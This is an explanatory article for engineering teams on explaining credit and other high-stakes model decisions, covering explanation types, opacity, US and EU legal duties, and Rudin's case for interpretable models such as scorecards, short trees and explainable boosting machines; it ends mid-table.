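# Explainable Models and the Black-Box Defence: Trade-offs for Engineering Teams

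## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how people can understand the outputs of statistical and machine-learning models. Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use such models to make decisions about individuals. The models range from one-page scorecards to neural networks with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The teams that build and run them often have to explain a particular decision to someone. An adequate explanation depends on who asks for it and how they intend to use it.

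A lender might use a model to predict the chance that an applicant will default on a loan, and refuse anyone whose predicted chance exceeds 20%.

| Applicant | Predicted chance of default | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10% | Loan |
| High debt only | 14% | Loan |
| Recent missed payment only | 16% | Loan |
| High debt and recent missed payment | 30% | Refusal |

One applicant has high debt and a missed payment, and the lender refuses her. High debt alone adds 4 percentage points to the typical score and a missed payment alone adds 6, and neither would be enough for a refusal by itself. If the model only added the two effects together, she would score 20%, which is within the limit, and she would get the loan. She actually scores 30%, and the other 10 points come from the combination of the two problems, which statisticians call an interaction.

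### Five questions about one refusal

The applicant who wants to know why the model produced this output for her is asking for a local explanation, which describes how the model arrived at a single prediction. A global explanation describes how the model arrives at its predictions in general. Both definitions follow the ISO/IEC (2025) technical specification on explainability.

Lenders already write local explanations. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes an ordinary mortgage refusal letter, which cites a low credit score, a high ratio of debt to income and insufficient collateral. It calls this naming of the main factors "rationale explainability", which is what US credit law requires. "Model explainability" would cover every factor and how much each one weighed. In the example, the usual letter would correctly list high debt and a recent missed payment,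 but it would not tell the applicant that the lender accepts people with only one of the two. The lender would find it harder to tell her how much each counted, because their separate effects, 4 and 6, account for only half of the 20 points between her and a typical applicant. Any feature attribution, an explanation that assigns each input a share of the result, needs a rule for dividing the rest. Shapley values are one widely used rule.

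She will probably also ask what would change the result. A counterfactual explanation states which differences in the input would have done so. With ordinary debt she would have scored 16%, and without the missed payment 14%. Either score would have got her the loan. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, suggest that such explanations may suit lay people better than technical accounts.

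A loan applicant can pay down her debt but cannot undo a missed payment, so a helpful lender would talk about the debt. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user can pick out the inputs the person controls, and can favour comprehension over faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what the model computed. "Reduce your debt" is good advice, but it leaves out the missed payment, which on its own moves the score more than the debt does.

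The lender's internal validators, who are independent of the model's builders, test whether the model is sound and fit for its purpose. They are less interested in this one applicant than in the global question of whether the jump to 30% reflects how such borrowers behave or comes from a handful of unlucky cases in the training data. The table above is a complete global explanation because the model has only two yes-or-no inputs. With thirty, it would need more than a billion rows. Refusal letters could not replace it, since even a thousand letters citing high debt and a missed payment would not show that the model approves people who have only one of the two.

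A supervisor, the public authority that oversees the lender, also asks the global question, often to find out whether the model discriminates unlawfully. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly argue that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers.

A court hearing the applicant's complaint may ask whether the decision was justified, which is separate from how the model reached it. ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision process, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not the system relied on it. Suppose the lender's records show that 30% of past borrowers with both problems defaulted. Those records would support the refusal even if the model had reached the same figure another way, say through her postcode. Conversely, a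 faithful account of the calculation can expose an unjustified refusal, for instance if the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name. ISO/IEC count either kind as an explanation, so a team can meet their definition without saying anything about causes, and anyone who receives an explanation should ask which kind it is.

Suppose the applicant scored 16% on Monday and 30% on Tuesday, and she insists that nothing in her finances changed. The engineer on call has to find out which version of the model ran, what inputs reached it, whether a data feed delivered somebody else's debt figure, and whether a member of staff overrode the result. Two more of Debevoise's categories apply here. "Process explainability" covers the steps that people and software took, and "data explainability" covers the information that went in. No analysis of the model can recover these facts if the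 lender kept no decision record, which is the stored inputs, model version, settings and outputs needed to examine a decision later.

A single document will rarely serve all of these people. ISO/IEC point out that developers need an explanation in terms of the system's characteristics so they can modify the system, and that end users may not understand the same explanation. Yet Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing requirements for financial models do not differentiate between audiences.

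### Complexity, secrecy and dependence on a vendor

A black-box model turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because somebody keeps it secret. ISO/IEC have two separate entries for the phrase. A closed box is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks inherent interpretability, meaning that its structure does not show its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. A model can be one without the other. If the lender hid its four-row table behind a web form, the table would be a closed box but not an opaque one. A large neural network whose developer has published every parameter is open to inspection but still opaque, because a person usually cannot understand a structure of millions of parameters.

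The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a similar distinction in 2019. Her example, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses, is a tool that courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect the tool because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that the model is simple enough to follow.

How opaque a complex model is depends on the reader as well as the model. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell listed technical illiteracy among the sources of opacity, but training can't remove all of it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes experts who could in principle understand a machine but in practice cannot, because it has too many connections and weights to go through. Institutions have the same difficulty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026)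 uses "complexity opacity" to mean that a reviewing body may understand each component and still lack the capacity to review the whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. If that is roughly right, a decision tree with 400 branches is too large to understand, even though decision trees are a readable type of model. A team therefore cannot show that people can understand its model just by naming the model's type.

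Secrecy is a choice, which the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) call deliberate opacity in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They examine the two usual reasons for it, protecting trade secrets and preventing people from gaming the system. They define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable behaviour that wins someone an unwarranted result. A loan applicant who learns that high debt counts against her and pays it down is not gaming the system, because she has lowered her credit risk, which is what the lender wanted to measure.

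Cofone and Strandburg also argue that decision-makers control how opaque their algorithms are, because they choose which ones to use. They conclude that nobody should take a claim of technical opacity at face value. Their argument concerns incentives and does not show that any given claim is false. Still, a team that chose a neural network over a scorecard can hardly say it had no control over the resulting opacity.

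This point applies less to a team that did not build its model. A lender that buys its scores from a vendor may be unable to explain a decision to an applicant, even if the model is simple and the vendor's staff understand it fully. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may be reluctant to explain how a proprietary model works or how they trained it, which makes independent validation difficult.

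UK financial firms commonly use third-party AI that they do not understand in depth. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. The survey found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, the ones that firms consider most important (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's own safety assurances (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权*, 2026). The percentages are rough because only about 100 firms completed the survey and they reported on themselves. Firms also have little reason to understate how well they know their own systems, so any error in the figures probably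 makes their understanding look better than it is.

Finding out which kind of opacity is present helps a team choose the right remedy. A simpler model or a better explanation technique may help with complexity, but neither helps when a vendor refuses to share information. In that case, the buyer needs to secure access in the contract before the purchase. Secrecy calls for disclosure, though not necessarily publication. Cofone and Strandburg propose different disclosures for the people a system judges, the public and commercial competitors, since each group would use the information differently. Under that approach, the lender could tell the applicant the main reasons for its decision and show its supervisor the whole model, without revealing its scoring formula to a rival.

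### Interpretability and explainability

Interpretability and explainability, the field's two central terms, have no settled meanings, and official bodies use them in nearly opposite ways. In the FSI paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at an output. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a person why the model produced that output.

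The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words the other way round. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, explainability refers to the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how"), and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output in the context of the system's purpose (the "why"). The reversal is not quite exact, because NIST's interpretability includes what the output means to the person using it. If the applicant is told that 30% means the model predicts three in ten such applicants will default, and that the lender's limit is 20%, she has some interpretability in NIST's sense but has learned nothing about the inner workings that the FSI paper refers to. NIST also uses a third word, transparency, for "what happened" in the system, which is close to what the engineer on call wants to know.

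Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their usage conflicts with NIST's. Debevoise's lawyers more or less agree with NIST. ISO/IEC do not separate the terms and put everything under "explainability". The US usage may change, since NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's page.

If an engineering team's purchasing contract demands an "interpretable" model, it could oblige the vendor to supply a model whose structure people can read, or only one whose output makes sense to its users. It is safer to specify what question the explanation must answer than to rely on the word "interpretable".

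The rest of this discussion follows the FSI usage because it fits the choices that teams face. Interpretability concerns whether people can follow a model's workings, and an inherently interpretable, or readable, model is one whose own structure shows how it computed each output. Explainability concerns whether people can get reasons for a model's outputs, from any source. An explanation is an account of a decision or a model that its audience can understand, and it may or may not be faithful. Every inherently interpretable model is therefore explainable, but an explainable model may not be interpretable, because a team can offer reasons for the output of a model whose workings nobody can follow. Both properties come in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a supervisor assessing whether a model is explainable may conclude "yes, to a certain extent" rather than a plain yes or no.

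### Three positions

Teams that have to answer for a model's decisions generally take one of three positions. Some build a readable model, such as a scorecard or a short decision tree, whose calculation is itself the explanation. Others keep a complex model and use a separate method to generate explanations of its outputs after it has run, known as post-hoc explanations. A third group holds that a model may be too complex to explain and that people should judge it by its tested results.

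In the loan case, a team of the first kind would show the applicant her line in the table. A team that relied on post-hoc methods would tell her how much each problem contributed to the decision, or give her a counterfactual. A team that relied on testing would give evidence that about 30 in 100 people with scores like hers default.

That last answer is one form of the black-box defence, the argument that a team need not, or cannot, explain a decision because the model is opaque. Sometimes the defence is only an excuse, especially when the opacity is really secrecy. A serious version draws on the view that people can establish a system's reliability without understanding how it works. Debevoise's lawyers also argue that a loan officer who turns down an applicant could not say exactly which factors moved her or how much each one weighed, and that nobody expects her to.

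## What laws and supervisors require teams to explain

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why, even if the loan officer cannot itemise her own thinking. Bank supervisors want evidence that the model behind the refusal is sound. The EU's AI Act will require further explanations for the organisation that buys a model, the employee who oversees it and the person it affects. To comply, an engineer needs to know what each duty requires the team to explain.

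### The refusal letter in US credit law

Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9) gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. Under the rule's wording, citing the lender's internal policies or saying that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. Lenders usually give reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "high ratio of debt to income".

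Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule, a lender that uses a credit-scoring system may give only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored. The lender also cannot omit a principal reason because it looks odd, and the interpretation gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without telling the applicant that hers was too short.

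The hard part for an engineer is deciding which reasons are "principal". The interpretation describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system and does not insist on either. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The choice can change the letter, as an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 70 shows:

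| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 10 | 22 | 24 |
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Time in job | 15 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | 96 |

The applicant's biggest shortfalls are debt (12 points) and payment history (10) when she is compared with people who just passed, but payment history (20) and time in job (17) when she is compared with all applicants. If the lender lists two reasons, its letter would put debt first under the first comparison and omit it under the second, even though the applicant and the scorecard are the same.

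That scorecard is among the most readable kinds of model. A neural network has no column of points to compare, so the team must first produce one, normally with a feature attribution method, and then defend the claim that it describes what the model scored. The interpretation allows methods other than the two it describes if they produce substantially similar results. The CFPB has withdrawn a circular that applied the duty to complex algorithms, but Regulation B makes no exception for them.

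The CFPB rewrote other parts of Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. It removed disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls harder on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up to meet particular social needs. Two law firms and a consumer advocacy group list the same three changes, in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. None of the changes concerns the refusal notice. A change to the notice would affect every lender in the country, so it is hard to believe that all three organisations would have missed it.

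Lenders must still give applicants reasons, but they now have less cause to explain their models as a whole. In the CFPB's view, a lender no longer breaches ECOA merely because its model refuses one ethnic group far more often than another. NCLC reports that a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to vacate the rule, so this could change again.

### What bank supervisors ask about a model

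US bank examiners have a separate interest in whether a bad model could cost the bank money. From 2011 they worked from a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

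The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it. In a footnote, however, they keep the power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, and rule-based software that applies no such theory, so a hand-written rule that refuses anyone with a missed payment is probably not a model. A scorecard that a bank estimates from repayment data probably is one, even if it fits on one page. Readability still helps the bank, because the agencies treat complexity as a source of risk and want the rigour of testing to match it.

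Validation under the Federal Reserve guidance has three components. Validators assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. They compare the model's outputs with what later happened. In the loan example, they would check whether about 30% of borrowers with both problems defaulted. They also monitor whether the model keeps performing as clients and markets change.

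An opaque model causes the most trouble in the first component, but the agencies allow for this. They write that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Benchmarking doesn't require the lender to explain the complex model. The lender could run its neural network and its old scorecard on the same applicants and investigate the cases where they disagree. This gives some official support to judging a complex model by its tested results, but only when the lender is answering to these agencies, and benchmarks can't supply the reasons for a refusal letter.

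When a bank buys a model, the agencies accept that the vendor may withhold code, data or methodology. They still describe it as sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave the controls to each bank's general risk management. The letter gives no date for separate guidance. If a bank uses a language model to summarise loan files and a summary leads to a refusal, the bank still owes the applicant the reasons for it under Regulation B.

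Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK, along with the US guidelines of the time. They found that only a couple mention explainability by name. In the others it is implicit, because a team that has to document a model's theory, logic and limitations will struggle if nobody can follow the model. The review is now out of date on the US, where it covers the old guidance, and on Canada, where it lists guideline E-23 as a draft. Canada's supervisor published the final version in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. In the draft, the supervisor expected validators to make sure that the relevant stakeholders could understand the model.

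The guidelines differ most on models that a firm buys from a vendor. Japan's supervisor concedes that validators may have to work from the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, says a firm must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Many UK firms would find that rule difficult to meet. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which half of the firms said they only partly understood their AI because they used third-party models.

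Most of these supervisors also demand more of riskier models. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority counts a lack of explainability as a form of complexity, which raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the guidelines make explainability matter most for models that lack it. A team that chooses a model nobody can understand also takes on more validation work.

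Insurance supervisors have come closest to naming techniques. In a 2025 paper that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could deploy complex systems only alongside tools such as Shapley values or LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. Where the risk is high or the tools fall short, insurers could consider a simpler model. If a highly complex system still falls short of the desired explainability, the association recommends compensating measures such as tighter data management and human oversight. These are suggestions, and they leave insurers several options.

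All of this guidance concerns explanations to boards, validators and examiners. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the model-risk guidelines do not explicitly cover what a firm owes the customers its models affect.

### The audiences in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does cover them, along with several other audiences. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud, according to the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also includes systems that filter job applications, mark students' work or price life and health insurance. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it, and the deployer, which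 uses it. A lender that builds a credit model for its own use will generally be both.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. "Interpret" here is closer to NIST's sense, understanding what an output means in context, than to seeing the model's inner workings. The provider must also supply instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. For a credit model, the instructions might warn that predictions are less reliable for applicants with short credit histories.

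One item in the list deals directly with explanation. It requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On a plain reading, a provider whose system lacks such capabilities has nothing to describe under that item. The provider would still have to meet the general duty, and might try to do so by giving good information about what a score means and when to distrust it.

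Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it in use can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Engineers would meet this duty mostly with a review screen and a working override, because a long technical report would do little to help someone reviewing forty applications in a morning.

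The authorities get technical documentation, and Annex IV prescribes its contents. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the annex, the documentation must cover the general logic of the system, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters. A team that chooses a neural network over a scorecard will therefore have to write down its reasons, which will be easier when it makes the choice than two years later.

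Article 86 gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

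The first of these goes beyond a US refusal letter. The lender in the loan example would have to say whether the model's 30% alone decided the outcome or whether an employee reviewed the file and could still have approved the loan, so the team needs a record of the procedure. The second resembles the list of principal reasons, but it covers the elements of the *decision*, which may include the 20% limit that the lender set outside the model.

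### When the EU duties start

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The law's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

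The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is also postponed. In a presentation to member states' officials, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission reasoned that until Article 6 applies, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody is subject to Article 86 and it has no practical effect.

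The Commission gave that answer in December 2025 about its own proposal, which had more flexible start dates. The final law postpones the same sections, so the reasoning also applies to it, although it does not bind a court. An applicant refused a loan today could argue that the lender's system is high-risk simply because Annex III lists it, but that case would be hard to win because a listed system becomes high-risk only through Article 6. For now, she would do better with other routes, such as the right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

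Article 111 is less noticed but may matter for longer. It applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a vendor launches a credit model in November 2027 and does not change its design, a literal reading exempts the deployer as well as the provider. Someone refused credit in 2029 partly because of that model may then have no right under Article 86. Credit models rarely go unchanged for long, however, and vendors and regulators may well disagree over whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design.

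The standards that caused the delay were unfinished when the Omnibus took effect. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes many of the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures as still in development. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk in May 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* puts the deadline for the final version in August 2027, which would leave providers of credit models about four months to act on it. According to the Council of the EU document, the Commission has told member states that the standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. A team that wants to start now has to work from the Act's articles.

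### No required method and no pass mark

None of these texts requires a readable model or prescribes a technique for explaining an unreadable one. Regulation B comes closest with its two methods for choosing reasons, but both are optional. The texts call for "specific" reasons, "sufficient" transparency and "meaningful" explanations, but don't define how good an explanation has to be. For supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say the threshold depends on the context and on what the assessor requires. The Swiss financial regulator, for example, examined explainability more closely when firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors or auditors.

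Readings of Article 86 already differ. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European federation of consumer groups, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. This standard would be useful to engineers because they can test explanations against it. If the lender had attached another customer's missed payment to the applicant's file, a letter that mentioned "a missed payment in March" would let her spot the error, while one that mentioned "payment history" might not. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published the more sceptical view that it may add little to the equivalent right in the GDPR.

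A team cannot wait for a court to settle these questions, so it will have to write its own standard and apply it consistently. The lender might decide that its letters must name every factor that would have reversed the refusal if that factor alone had been normal. In the first section's example, both the high debt and the missed payment qualify. The rule fails for an applicant with five serious problems, because fixing any single one would not get her the loan, so her letter would give no reasons. The lender would need a second rule for such applicants, and it should test its standard to find gaps like this before someone complains.

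The table lists the main duties from an engineer's perspective. The AI Act dates apply to credit scoring and other Annex III uses.

| Duty | Audience | Question | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B notice | Refused applicant | Which scored factors counted most against me? | Letter with reason codes, backed by a documented method for choosing them |
| SR 26-2 (not enforceable) | Validators and bank examiners | Is the design sound, and do the predictions hold up? | Validation report with benchmarks and outcome tests |
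| AI Act, Article 13 (from 2 December 2027) | Deployer | What does this output mean, and when should we distrust it? | Instructions for use |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from 2 December 2027) | Person overseeing the system | Should I follow this output or override it? | Review screen with a working override |
| AI Act, Annex IV (from 2 December 2027) | Authorities | Why did you build it this way? | Technical documentation |
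| AI Act, Article 86 (no practical effect before 2 December 2027, in the Commission's view) | Affected person | What part did the AI play, and what decided my case? | Individual explanation, backed by a record of the procedure |

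## The case for building models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that teams should build readable models for decisions that seriously affect people, even though the law does not require it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin starts with the common kind of post-hoc explanation, in which a second, simpler model imitates the first. If the imitation always matched the original, the team could throw the original away. Otherwise, the imitation is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a person who receives one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

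The lender in the loan example might explain its model with a simpler imitation that only adds the separate effects of high debt and a missed payment. Suppose 5% of applicants have both problems. The imitation scores them at 20% and so approves them. It agrees with the real model about the other 95% of applicants but gets every refusal wrong, and refused applicants are the people to whom the lender owes reasons.

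An imitation can also match a model's outputs but calculate them differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to scores from COMPAS, the proprietary court tool from the first section. The simple model depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS could have produced the same scores without using race as an input.

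This part of the argument is weaker against explanations that do not imitate the whole model. The lender can rerun its model with ordinary debt, get 16%, and tell the applicant the result. That statement is true of the model, however complex it is. Rudin considers such counterfactuals insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that matters may differ from person to person.

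The rest of her case depends on the factual claim that a readable model usually performs about as well as a complex one when the data come as a table with meaningful columns, such as income and age. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

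Rudin's best-known example is a model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years, which an algorithm called CORELS produced from data on Broward County, Florida. The whole model is a rule that predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates on those data were similar to those of COMPAS, which by her count needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain a mistake, compared with about 5% of five-item forms. The short model's faults are also easy to see. A defence lawyer could object at once that it predicts arrest for every 18-year-old man, including those with no record.

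Rudin concludes that teams should use a readable model where one exists. She suggests a possible law against deploying a black-box model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one is available. She also suggests a milder rule that would require anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A team could make this comparison voluntarily, and it would supply much of the written rationale for design choices that Annex IV of the AI Act requires.

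### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the many different models that fit the same data about equally well, to explain how a one-page model could perform as well as a neural network. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after a Japanese film in which four people describe the same crime in different ways. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set as every model in a given class whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the lowest error in that class. If the best model gets 27% of cases wrong and the margin is 1 percentage point, the set includes every model that gets at most 28% wrong.

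For a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO released loan data and asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried seven kinds of model on the data in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, and a readable model scored highest, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. The models relied on different inputs. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the error measure by 18% for boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, but by only 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling the share of available credit that borrowers had used raised it by 3% for boosted trees and 23% for logistic regression.

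A geometric argument explains why a large Rashomon set, the region of good models, would contain simple ones. Each possible model is a point, and models that predict alike lie close together. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower tree that predicts nearly the same. If the Rashomon set has room for a ball of radius δ, the simple model near the ball's centre lies inside the ball and is therefore good too. If the set has room for four separate balls, it contains at least four simple models.

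Noise in the outcomes tends to make this region large. In the loan example, 30 of every 100 borrowers with both problems default, and nothing in the data shows which 30. A more complex model can only memorise which borrowers in the training data happened to default. That makes it worse on new applicants, so the analyst has to simplify. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes this process and argues that good models make up a larger share of the simpler class.

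The argument is much weaker for problems with little noise. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair and complex neural networks dominate. The outputs of a finished black-box model usually have no noise either, since the same input gives the same score. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a simple imitation of such a model to lose accuracy, even where a simple model trained on the real outcomes would not. A team may therefore be able to replace a black-box model with a simple one even when a simple model would explain it poorly.

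A team still needs a way to find the simple model. Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard methods, which takes little effort. If they all perform about equally well without overfitting, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

A large Rashomon set, meaning many models with about the same accuracy, has a drawback for applicants. These models can produce different decisions about the same person, so a readable model can accurately show why an applicant was refused even though another equally accurate scorecard would have approved her.

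### Scorecards and short decision trees

A scorecard adds up points and converts the total into a risk. Rudin reproduces one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Three of its five items concern prior arrests, one adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and one subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

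People have written scorecards by hand since at least 1928, when a criminologist's parole model gave points for being a "ne'er do well". An algorithm can instead choose the points that minimise this quantity:

error on the training data + λ × number of items

The number λ is the penalty for each extra item. If the error is the share of cases the model gets wrong and λ is 0.01, an item is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least 1 percentage point. Finding the best card is hard because the points must be whole numbers. With ten possible items and points from −10 to 10, there are about 17 trillion possible cards. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression is quicker but tends to give a less accurate card. Specialised algorithms can rule out most of the cards without checking them, and they take minutes when the number of inputs is moderate.

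A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. The lender's tree would ask whether the applicant has high debt and, if so, whether she has recently missed a payment. If both answers were yes, the lender would refuse her. CART, an algorithm from 1984, builds a tree by choosing the question that looks best at each step, then trims the result. It doesn't search for the best tree overall, and Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be enough.

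Newer algorithms search across whole trees and penalize size, much as the scorecard formula does. Rudin and colleagues used one on the FICO data and in 8.1 seconds got a tree with seven end points and about 72% accuracy, close to the neural network's. Breiman, who helped create CART, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading CART, and that a better tree may exist that CART cannot find. A team that tries only an old algorithm could also underestimate how well trees predict.

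### Additive models with pairwise terms

Scorecards and short trees are coarse, since they divide people into a few groups. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, and some versions add terms for pairs of inputs:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a base that applies to everyone, each fᵢ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a small table or heat map for two inputs together. In the loan example, the base, the refused applicant's debt, her missed payment and the combination add up to a score of 10 + 4 + 6 + 10 = 30. The lender can see each term and change it. If its validators found that the last 10 points came from a handful of unlucky borrowers, the lender could delete that term. The applicant would then score 20% and get the loan.

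The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how the algorithm fits small decision trees to the remaining errors, using one input at a time. It cycles through the inputs repeatedly until the trees for each input add up to a detailed curve. It then looks for pairs of inputs that account for the errors still left. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) notes that cross-validation, which tests the model on data left out of training, determines how many pairs to keep.

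Different terms can produce the same totals, so the terms are less definite than they look. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper on ground movement, describes the usual convention of shifting each term so that it averages zero over the training data. The right-hand column shows how the refused applicant's score would break down if the four kinds of loan applicant were equally common and the algorithm fitted single inputs before pairs.

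| Term | Compared with a typical applicant | Compared with the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10 | 17.5 |
| High debt | +4 | +4.5 |
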